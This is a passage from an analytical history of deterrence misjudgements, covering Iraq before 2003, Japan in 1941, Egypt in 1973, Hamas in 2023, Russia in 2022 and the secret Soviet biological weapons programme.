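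They did not think a nuclear weapon would let him seize Kuwait again either. He could protect his conquest only by threatening a nuclear attack that would bring about his own destruction, and they expected him to withdraw rather than die. They also doubted that he would give a nuclear weapon to al-Qaeda, because he had spent twenty years and a fortune trying to get one, would lose all control over how the terrorists used it, and could never be sure that the Americans would not trace it to him or attack on suspicion alone.

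Mearsheimer and Walt quoted Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, against her own government. In 2000 she had written in Foreign Affairs that there need be "no sense of panic" about regimes like Iraq's, and that the "first line of defense" should be a clear statement of deterrence. If they acquired weapons of mass destruction, the weapons would be "unusable" because any attempt to use them would bring "national obliteration". The quotation is accurate, but Mearsheimer and Walt left out what she had written about Iraq a few paragraphs earlier. She thought nothing would change there until Saddam was gone, and wanted the United States to mobilise whatever resources it could to remove him. In 2000 she thought Saddam could be deterred and also wanted him overthrown, and these views do not conflict.

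The intelligence agencies also treated the two questions separately. On 7 October 2002, the day of Bush's speech in Cincinnati, the CIA (2002) sent the Senate Intelligence Committee a letter that declassified part of the testimony from a closed hearing. Senator Carl Levin had asked how likely Saddam was to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction if he did not feel threatened. A senior intelligence official judged the likelihood "low" for the foreseeable future. When Levin asked how likely Saddam was to use such weapons if the United States attacked first and Saddam thought he was finished, the official answered, "Pretty high, in my view."

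According to the letter, Saddam might even help Islamist terrorists attack the United States with such weapons as his "last chance to exact vengeance". If the CIA was right, the invasion Bush was considering was the event most likely to cause the attack he feared. George Tenet, the agency's director, said there was "no inconsistency" with the president's views, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. He could point to the letter's statement that Saddam would be more likely to use the weapons as his arsenal grew. That supports fighting early if a war is coming anyway, but it does not show that Saddam would attack unprovoked.

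The agencies had completed a longer assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate, a few days before. The declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), shows how confident they were in some of its main judgements.

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but will probably have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate |
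| When Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction | Low |
| Whether he would secretly attack targets inside the United States | Low |
| Whether he would share such weapons with al-Qaeda if desperate | Low |

The agencies were confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction but had little confidence in their judgements about whether it would use them. The war's supporters needed to be right about both. Analysts also wrote that Iraq seemed for now to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because it feared that exposure would strengthen the American case for war.

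### What investigators and captured records showed

After the invasion, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspection mission, took over the American-led search for Iraq's weapons. His report of September 2004 concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. His team found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his programmes once UN sanctions ended, although nobody found a written plan. The Foreign Policy Association's *On WMD and the Origins of the Iraq War* reports that he later said the administration's case was not a lie but "just wrong."

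In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about those weapons. Analysts had assumed that Saddam was hiding weapons, as he had before, and took the lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding them well.

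American intelligence overestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 war partly because it had underestimated the programme before the 1991 war. It had thought then that Iraq was eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, but inspectors later learned that Iraq might have had one by 1993. Bush used this history in his Cincinnati speech, and Pollack (2003), in *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq*, also cited the poor record of such predictions. The agencies were determined not to miss another programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and part of its dissent looks much better in hindsight. The bureau thought Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort, but it saw no compelling case that Iraq had a full programme and judged that the aluminium tubes behind much of the alarm were probably for artillery rockets.

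One reason Saddam did not do more to prove that he had disarmed was his fear of Iran. In 2004 he told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. Duelfer's report also treated Iran as his main reason for wanting weapons of mass destruction. Doubt about whether he still had them could therefore protect him by deterring Iran. This was a fairly rational policy, but he had no way to keep Iran in doubt without also alarming Washington.

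Deliberate ambiguity about weapons cannot fully explain Saddam's conduct. He gave that explanation as a prisoner, when he had reason to make his conduct sound deliberate, and by late 2002 his government was letting inspectors in and saying it had no banned weapons. He also assumed that the Americans already knew Iraq had none. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the Iraqi government made important decisions about inspectors in 1998 on the assumption that a superpower must be well informed. In fact, Washington lost almost all knowledge of what was happening inside Iraq once the inspectors left.

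The Iraqi and American governments had misunderstood each other since the 1991 ceasefire. Saddam expected inspectors to make a few visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave, while officials in Washington expected his regime to fall soon. *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (Duelfer and Dyson, 2011) traces how such misperceptions became both a cause and a result of the conflict. Duelfer had unusual access to the evidence because he knew the American agencies well and his team had questioned Iraq's captured leaders. Each government also showed the attribution bias described earlier, taking the other's hostile acts as proof of a fixed intention.

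Studies of the captured records also support Pollack's description of how Saddam made decisions. Kevin Woods, who led the Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study of the records and of interviews with Iraqi commanders, found that Saddam was very good at keeping power but incompetent in foreign affairs. He let his intelligence services give him only raw information and did the analysis himself. Surviving officers told the researchers that the commanders of the Special Republican Guard, which protected him from coups, got the job through nepotism, stupidity and cowardice. Such men would neither overthrow him nor correct him. In early 2003 Saddam expected France and Russia to help prevent a war, and thought that if one came, the Americans would stop short of Baghdad.

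Better information might not have saved Saddam. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, a review of Steve Coll's book about the two governments, describes the compromise that might have prevented the war, in which Iraq would have fully communicated its disarmament and the United States would have accepted a weakened Saddam in power. American officials gave him little reason to believe they would spare him if he complied, because their policy was to remove him. In a speech in Cincinnati, Bush told Saddam that disarming was his only chance to avoid war, but also said that both his administration and Bill Clinton's considered regime change the only certain way to remove the danger.

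On 17 March 2003 Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. The political scientist Paul Avey writes in the chapter *Iraq versus the United States* that Iraq was willing to concede most American demands and chose to fight only when the United States would accept nothing short of regime change. Saddam's refusal to leave is weak evidence of whether he could have been deterred from anything else, because by complying he would have lost almost everything that a war threatened to take.

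### A bomb as cover for an ordinary war

Some of the captured records support the pessimists. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) argue that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes. In 1978 he told a group of officers that if Arab armies advanced on Israel, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb and they would have to stop. If the Arabs had a bomb too, he said, each side would deter the other from using one, and the armies could go on fighting.

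Saddam Hussein returned to the idea at a private meeting in March 1979, a few months before he became president. He wanted to get one nuclear weapon from the Soviet Union and was willing to "sit and refrain from using it" unless Israel attacked Iraqi or Syrian civilians. He believed the weapon would allow Arab armies to fight a "patient war" lasting many months, retake the land Israel had captured in 1967 and "drown the enemy with rivers of blood". He thought the Arab armies would win because they were larger and could tolerate more casualties.

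When two sides deter each other from nuclear war, each may feel freer to start smaller wars, a danger scholars call the stability–instability paradox. Saddam's plan relied on this effect. He accepted that Israel could deter him from using a nuclear bomb first, and for that reason expected to be able to fight Israel without using one.

There are reasons to doubt that these remarks were a war plan. Saddam never explained how Iraq would supply an army so far from home, whether Syria and Jordan would cooperate, or why Israel would hold back if it thought it was losing. He was also speaking more than twenty years before the 2003 war. But he had attacked Iran and Kuwait with very little preparation, so he might have acted on a poorly developed plan. Raad Hamdani, an Iraqi officer who later became one of his trusted subordinates, believed that he meant it. The missile attacks on Israel in 1991 followed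 the same reasoning, with chemical weapons in the role he had described for a nuclear bomb.

Mearsheimer and Walt argued that a nuclear Iraq could not hold conquered territory because its threats would not be believable. They may have been right, but Saddam apparently thought otherwise, and he would have decided whether to attack. His apparent view is the strongest evidence against their argument. His opponents might eventually have defeated him, as they did in 1991, but only by fighting a nuclear-armed state. *Deterrence Lessons Iraq*, which draws on the captured records, describes him as "extremely hard, occasionally even impossible, to deter", for reasons that had little to do with irrationality.

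### Which judgements were right

The administration and nearly all the intelligence agencies were wrong about the weapons. Mearsheimer and Walt also wrote as though Saddam had chemical and biological weapons, but the mistake weakened their argument much less than the administration's, because they claimed that the United States could deter him whatever weapons he had.

Bush told Congress in January 2003 that nothing, including sanctions, isolation and missile strikes, had restrained Saddam from pursuing banned weapons. Duelfer's findings show that Saddam had stopped making them, in large part because he wanted to escape sanctions. The claim that pressure could not restrain him from rebuilding his arsenal was therefore a false alarm. Alterman, in *Coercive Diplomacy against Iraq, 1990–98*, notes that in the twelve years after the Gulf War Iraq made no serious attack on its neighbours and no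 substantial gains in its weapons programmes, a result that would have seemed optimistic at the start. He also doubts that the same policies would have worked for another twelve years. Support for sanctions was weakening, and Saddam seems to have been waiting for them to end.

The claim that Saddam might arm terrorists has not held up well. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the available intelligence had contradicted statements by Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction for attacks on the United States. Mearsheimer and Walt's reasons for doubting the claim still look sound. But Saddam had no such weapons in 2003, so events did not test whether he would have withheld them from terrorists.

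Pollack was wrong about how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb but largely right about Saddam, who badly misread his enemies, had advisers who hid bad news from him, and saw nuclear weapons as cover for conquest. It is impossible to know whether American threats would have deterred a nuclear-armed Saddam, because he never had the weapon.

The war also left the CIA's most alarming forecast untested. A CIA official had told Levin that Saddam would probably use chemical or biological weapons if he thought he was finished, and the secret orders of 1991 suggest that this was a reasonable fear. American troops took Baghdad in April 2003 without facing a chemical attack, but Saddam had no chemical or biological weapons left to use.

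## Enemies wrongly thought to be deterred

Governments have also made the opposite mistake, believing an enemy was deterred while it was preparing to attack. The United States made this mistake with Japan in 1941, and Israel with Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023. Each time the defender was much stronger, and its officials reasoned that such a weak enemy would not start a major war.

### Japan in 1941

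Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could threaten the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in America. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), he meant to let some oil through and withhold the rest as leverage. But officials who wanted a harder policy, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every licence, and the oil stopped. When Roosevelt found out, he let the embargo stand.

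Japan had enough oil stored for 18 to 24 months of normal use, or less if it fought a major campaign. The United States would reopen trade only if Japan withdrew from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that they would have to give up Manchuria and Korea next. A paper for an imperial conference on 6 September predicted that if Japan gave way, the United States would demand "more and more concessions".

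Few of these leaders expected to win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had said that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence after that. The September paper described an American surrender as almost impossible. It said that Japanese victories in Southeast Asia, or a German victory over Britain, might turn American opinion against the war. Many officers also thought Americans were too fond of comfort to endure a long war.

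Japan's leaders chose war because they thought restraint would be at least as bad as defeat. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the September conference that the country faced national ruin whether it fought or gave in, and so had to fight. In the condition for restraint, this makes R as low as −C. With the numbers used earlier (a gain of 10 and a cost of 20), an actor that is 90 per cent sure of defeat expects −17 from fighting and −20 from restraint, so it fights.

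American rearmament made waiting look even worse. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had about 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage, and it expected to have only 30 per cent by 1944. In the last major debate, on 1 November, the foreign and finance ministers argued against starting a war. Nagano could not promise victory, but he kept saying that it would be better to fight now than later, and both ministers eventually consented.

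Acheson was not alone in Washington in thinking that no rational Japanese leader would attack. In early September, Stanley Hornbeck wrote in *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations* that he saw "a low minimum of likelihood that Japan will make war on us". He pointed out that Japan was struggling in China, had easier targets nearer home and was waiting for clear signs of a German victory. He also wrote that Japan was "in a hole" and suffering real hardship, while the United States was not, but he took this only as a sign of weakness and concluded that the tension could continue indefinitely.

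In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned in early November that Japan would probably risk "national hara-kiri" rather than yield to embargoes. He wanted Washington to decide whether its aims justified a war instead of assuming that economic pressure would prevent one, but he did not ask for concessions on principle.

The United States had also tried to deter Japan militarily, by keeping its fleet at Pearl Harbor and sending long-range bombers to the Philippines. Yamamoto observed that a fleet close enough to strike Japan was also within Japan's reach. Roosevelt never told Tokyo that an attack on British or Dutch colonies would mean war with the United States, partly because he could not be sure that Congress would agree. By late November American leaders expected an attack somewhere in the Pacific and had warned their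 commanders. Their worst misjudgement came earlier, when they chose a policy that relied on Japan backing down.

Record thinks a compromise might have avoided the war. Japan's ambassador in Washington proposed that Japan withdraw its troops from southern Indochina and the United States resume oil exports to Japan, restoring the position before July. The heads of the US army and navy favoured such a deal to gain time. Record's view differs from the claim that Roosevelt goaded Japan into attacking, which an article in Prologue Magazine rejects as unsupported by the archives.

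The main evidence against Record's view is that an imperial conference on 2 July had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States before the embargo began. But officials had worded the conference's decision toughly partly to win over a difficult foreign minister, so it does not prove that they had already decided on war. Even a short delay might have mattered, because Japan's hopes depended partly on a German victory, and the Soviet army began driving the Germans back from Moscow two days before Pearl Harbor.

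### Egypt and Israel in 1973

In 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in six days and took the Sinai peninsula from Egypt. Israeli Military Intelligence came to believe that Egypt would not go to war again until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis called this "the conception".

Israel believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power. This belief rested on good information about what Egyptian leaders had once thought, but President Anwar Sadat dropped the air-power requirement in late 1972. That December, Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli Military Intelligence, said the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero", according to Israel State Archives' *The Winds of War*.

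Sadat planned a limited war, whereas the conception was a reasonable account of what Egypt would need to defeat Israel. Valens Global's *Sadat's War Strategy* quotes him as talking of recapturing "even 4 inches of Sinai territory", by which he meant a foothold. In his *Strategic Directive from President Sadat to the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces* of 5 October 1973, he ordered the army to end the military deadlock, inflict the greatest possible losses on Israel and liberate land in stages. Missile batteries beside the canal could protect his troops from Israeli aircraft for the first few miles, so he did not need bombers that could reach Israel's airfields.

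Sadat also thought that waiting had failed. In *Directive from President Sadat to the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces*, Sadat (1973) complained that Israel had occupied Arab land for more than six years and that Egypt had tried every possible way to find a solution. His R in the condition for restraint was low, and he had found an act that could succeed even if Egypt lost the war. Israel's military superiority deterred him from trying to conquer Israel, so he planned a limited attack instead. Israeli analysts assumed that it would deter him from any large war.

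The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, blamed it first on "obdurate adherence" to the conception. Egypt and Syria had massed forces of unprecedented size along the front lines, but Military Intelligence explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as another exercise. It still rated the probability of war as "low" in its summary on 5 October. Zeira warned of war at about 4.30 the next morning and expected the attack at six in the evening, but it came at two in the afternoon.

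Zeira's reassurances had seemed reliable partly because of an alarm that spring. The army had raised its readiness in case Egypt attacked, but he had thought war unlikely, and no war came.

Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves. The army based its defence plans on that promise, so it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for the promise. It also criticised Zeira for not using other means of gathering information that might have exposed the attack. These had seemed unnecessary to him because he was confident that Egypt would not attack.

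Only one body in Israel assessed intelligence, so ministers had no other estimate to compare with Zeira's. The commission recommended removing him, his head of research and the army's chief of staff. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct personal responsibility. It praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack, but she resigned in the same month as the commission's report.

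The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* records that American analysts considered whether Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose, but wrongly judged that he would not attack. A December 1973 review called the available intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate".

Israel recovered and surrounded an Egyptian army, but more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died. Sadat got the negotiations he wanted, and Egypt regained Sinai by treaty. He had judged the political value of a limited war better than the analysts who thought starting one would be irrational.

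### Hamas in 2023

On 7 October 2023 thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border into Israel. They killed about 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and took more than 250 hostages. The Israeli army published its inquiry in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, published a summary of its own inquiry days later.

The Israeli army believed that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. It saw the group's leader there, Yahya Sinwar, as a pragmatist, according to FDD's *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025). After eleven days of fighting in May 2021, the army concluded that Hamas had suffered heavy losses and was deterred from major action. But the Shin Bet's inquiry found that Hamas had emerged from that fighting stronger and used Iranian and Qatari money to build up its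 forces, Ynet reports.

Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet learned of a Hamas plan to invade Israel as early as 2018 but did not consider it a realistic threat. In 2022, Military Intelligence obtained a version it called "Jericho Wall" and also dismissed it as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The army's planners thought Hamas might at worst cross the border at eight points, but it had more than 60 attack routes, a military official said in Class FM's *Israel's army admits failures in staving off Oct. 7, 2023, Hamas attack*.

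Israeli analysts therefore held two comforting beliefs, that Hamas did not want a war and that it could not mount a large attack. Quillette's *The Perfect Failure* (2025) attributes the failure to the first belief but notes that the second gave the agencies confidence even if the first was wrong. The beliefs also reinforced each other. Analysts who think an enemy is deterred tend to read its invasion plan as a fantasy, which gives them less reason to ask whether it is deterred. At about 1 a.m. on the day of the attack, Shin Bet still judged in a report that Hamas did not want an escalation, according to Israel National News.

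Hamas encouraged these beliefs. The Israeli army found that Hamas had "systematically employed deception tactics", according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that Sinwar thought success depended on total surprise. Hamas stayed out when Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, fought Israel in August 2022 and May 2023. Israeli intelligence later learned that Hamas had come close to attacking on three earlier occasions and postponed each time.

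Israel had also tried to make restraint attractive. From 2018 to 2021 it allowed Qatari money into Gaza, widened the area where Gazans could fish and gave merchants permits to enter Israel, according to Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025). Such assurance should raise R if the adversary mainly wants to govern. But Arab News quotes the Shin Bet's finding that the "policy of quiet" had allowed a massive military build-up, with Qatari aid reaching Hamas's military wing. So the policy also improved Hamas's chances of success, which made an attack more attractive.

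The Israeli army admitted that it had not understood what Hamas wanted or how its leaders made decisions, according to Saudi Gazette's *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas attack* (2025). The army also found that its analysts had become less familiar with the group's religion, language and history. Analysts who knew more about these might have questioned sooner whether money and work permits could satisfy Sinwar.

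Both inquiries were internal, and each agency had reason to spread the blame. The Shin Bet said it had repeatedly warned that Israeli deterrence was weakening, and criticised the government for buying calm. Benjamin Netanyahu's office replied that the agency's chief had not even woken the prime minister on the night of the attack, The Public's Radio reports in *What went wrong*. In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers led by Sami Turgeman found several of the army's inquiries inadequate, and the chief of staff dismissed several senior officers over the failure.

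Hamas may still have been deterrable. Sinwar's repeated delays suggest that he was waiting for the right conditions, and a well-defended border might have persuaded him that the attack would fail. Israel saw little need for stronger border defenses because it thought its threats were already working.

### Why quiet is weak evidence

An enemy's restraint is evidence that it is deterred only if an enemy preparing to attack would have behaved differently. Hamas's restraint in 2022 and 2023 looked like good evidence that it was deterred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts start out 80 per cent sure of this, and expect Hamas to stay out of a given fight nine times in ten if it is deterred and half the time if it is not. After it stays out of two fights, they should be about 93 per cent sure. But if an undeterred Hamas saving itself for a surprise attack would also stay out nine times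 in ten, they should still be only 80 per cent sure.

The months of negotiation before Pearl Harbor were weak evidence that Japan had been deterred. Japan would have kept talking if it had wanted a settlement, but it also kept talking in Washington while its aircraft carriers crossed the Pacific. Egypt's repeated military exercises before the 1973 war were also misleading, because each one that ended peacefully made the next seem less alarming.

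Bar (2024), in *7 October*, describes how intelligence work can reinforce a mistaken belief that an enemy is deterred. Analysts' view of the world determines what information they ask for, and the information they receive then confirms that view. An agency that thinks an enemy is deterred will look less hard for preparations for an attack, find fewer of them and grow more confident.

A state can know about this danger and still misjudge its enemy. In the weeks before the Hamas attack, Israelis marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war by debating whether such a failure could happen again. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 war, had already reached three of the army's main findings about 2023, including that the army underestimated the enemy and missed warning signs.

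INSS (2024), a paper from an Israeli security institute, points out that the assumptions of political leaders and military commanders contribute to such failures, along with errors by intelligence agencies. In 1973 and 2023, Israeli leaders' policies depended on the adversary finding the status quo tolerable. They could have asked what Sadat or Sinwar expected to gain by waiting another five years, which they could not have learned from the balance of forces or the number of quiet months.

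### Russia in 2022

Even a government that correctly predicts an attack may have no threat that will stop it. In the autumn of 2021 American intelligence concluded that Vladimir Putin was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. The CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow in November to warn against it. In December President Joe Biden threatened Putin with severe economic sanctions, and his government later published much of its intelligence.

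French and German officials still doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his country's analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but like Acheson in 1941, they assumed that the other side's leader recognised it. In late January Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy.

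Putin probably expected a quick victory. American officials also thought Kyiv might fall within days, so they could hardly convince him that the invasion would fail. Biden had publicly ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine because he feared a war between nuclear powers. That left sanctions as the main threat, and Russia had been under Western sanctions since 2014 and had built up reserves of more than $600 billion.

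On 20 February 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris said the purpose of the sanctions was deterrence. Four days later, with Russian troops in Ukraine, President Biden said that "no one expected the sanctions to prevent anything from happening".

Putin might not have invaded Ukraine if he had expected to fight the United States. Since Biden was unwilling to make that threat, Putin may have been undeterrable. Assurances might also have restrained him. In July 2021 he wrote that the West was turning Ukraine into an "anti-Russia", which suggests that he thought time was against him. The United States offered talks on missiles and military exercises but refused to rule out Ukrainian membership of NATO. It is unclear whether ruling it out would have satisfied him, because he also denied that Ukrainians were a separate people and may have wanted control of the country whatever NATO did.

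## The Soviet biological weapons programme

A government can be wrong about an adversary's restraint for years without suffering an attack. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had just signed, while Western governments mostly behaved as if it had given up such weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. American officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the United States could already threaten a nuclear response to a biological attack. When his speechwriter, William Safire, asked about keeping a few biological weapons as a deterrent, Nixon replied that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". The army destroyed its stockpile of biological weapons,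 and the government began turning the laboratories over to civilian research.

That threat might have stopped Soviet leaders from spreading plague in a war, but it could hardly stop them from developing plague weapons, because nobody would believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a laboratory. The United States relied on a treaty to prevent development.

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. The Soviet and American governments then negotiated the final text, dropping the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. A government that suspected cheating could complain to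 the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Relying on this arrangement seemed a small risk to anyone who thought that the weapons were of little use and that nuclear threats would deter an attack with them.

### Biopreparat

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The programme had begun in 1928 and used germs found in nature. The expanded version would use genetic engineering to make them deadlier or harder to treat.

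A secret edict created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian biotechnology. The Soviet Union already had a large industry making medicines and dietary supplements by fermentation, so new laboratories and fermenters did not look out of place. But Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the biological weapons programme. The ministries of defence, health and agriculture had their own sites. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven of the plants were meant to start production if Soviet leaders expected a major war. Together they could have made thousands of tons of germs and toxins within a year of the order.

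Soviet scientists made weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola that kills more than 80 per cent of its victims. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a project called Hunter. Scientists tried to combine a bacterium and a virus so that an antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus. Most of the programme's more exotic research had not reached the armed forces by 1990. The Soviet Union had tested thirteen agents with the means to deliver them, but its stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified.

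Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from people who worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also interviewed about a dozen former Soviet scientists. These witnesses knew their own laboratories well, but none had the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions or planned to use the weapons.

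Alibek wrote in his memoir that the Soviet Union had prepared to put germs on intercontinental missiles aimed at American cities, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody completed or tested such a system. They could confirm only sprays and small bombs for medium-range aircraft, which could not have reached any American state except Alaska. Alibek may have repeated plans he had heard about, and defectors have some reason to make their knowledge sound important. Even without defectors' accounts, internal Soviet documents and Russia's own admission confirm that the programme existed.

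### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Davis (2014) blames "Nuclear Blindness". He argues that between 1972 and 1989 almost everyone on the Western side saw nuclear weapons as the only serious threat and as the answer to all the others. An official who believed that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack had little reason to look for preparations for one. Davis spent ten years in British defence intelligence, mostly working on the Soviet programme, and helped to debrief Pasechnik. He may be harsh on colleagues who had neglected his subject, but his explanation fits the thin intelligence record.

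In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. The disease killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts quickly rejected that explanation, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. They concluded that an accident had released anthrax spores into the air, but they thought meat from infected cattle had caused the later deaths, because people kept dying for nearly two months.

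The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He came to find the Soviet explanation plausible and defended it through much of the 1980s. In 1992 he was able to take a team to Sverdlovsk. They worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military biological site. Livestock had died further along the same line. In 1994 the team reported that the site had released the spores, as intelligence analysts had believed. They also found that people could fall ill weeks after breathing in spores, so the late deaths did not require a second cause. The analysts had wrongly attributed those deaths to contaminated meat.

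Even proof of a leak in 1979 would not have settled whether Moscow was breaking the treaty, because the treaty allows defensive work with dangerous germs. Washington nevertheless became more certain, and in 1984 it publicly accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological warfare programme, in a report quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The same report accused Moscow of involvement in the use of toxins in war, partly because of "yellow rain", yellow spots on leaves in Southeast Asia that Meselson and other scientists identified as bee droppings. The accusation about the offensive programme was correct, but the weakness of the toxin charge made it easier to dismiss.

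### Exposure and admission

Pasechnik's defection gave Western governments their first inside account of the programme's scale. It also caused an argument in Moscow. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents from the months that followed. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all the earlier denials. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea the next day.

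The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told James Baker, the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

It is less clear when Mikhail Gorbachev learned the truth. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove he knew of the illegal programme while he was denying it to Western leaders, and that discussions of it at Politburo level had begun in November 1986. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear before 15 May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent him a memo about the programme. The memo was selective, and Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to foreigners. But Gorbachev had at least some of the facts by the time of Shevardnadze's denial.

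Western experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, promised to close it, and said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. The Spectator (1993) reported that Russia told the United Nations all offensive work had stopped on the day of Yeltsin's decree, but in August 1992 the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they were still "very concerned".

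In September 1992 Russia agreed to let the United States and Britain visit its military biological sites. According to Davis, the Americans had already accepted that visits should be reciprocal. Russian negotiators asked to see American facilities that they knew Washington would refuse to open, then accused the West of hiding something. The talks ended in 1996 without access to the main military laboratories. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who ran the programme, but they kept their jobs. He may have meant his promises when he made them, but he did not make the Defence Ministry carry them out.

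### Why Moscow cheated

The papers from the original decision are still secret, so every account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork. One possible motive was a belief that the United States was cheating too. All the scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard at KGB briefings that the United States still had an offensive programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American biological weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet government was hiding its own weapons work in civilian institutes, which might have made it quicker to suspect the United States of doing the same.

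Soviet officers may also have misunderstood what Americans published. In 1970 an American army journal printed an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of official policy, because such an article in the Soviet Union would almost always have been one.

Soviet leaders may not have believed the accusation. Some scientists thought the briefings were crude propaganda, and Zilinskas assumes that the heads of the intelligence services knew the Americans had really stopped.

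American deception may have strengthened the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

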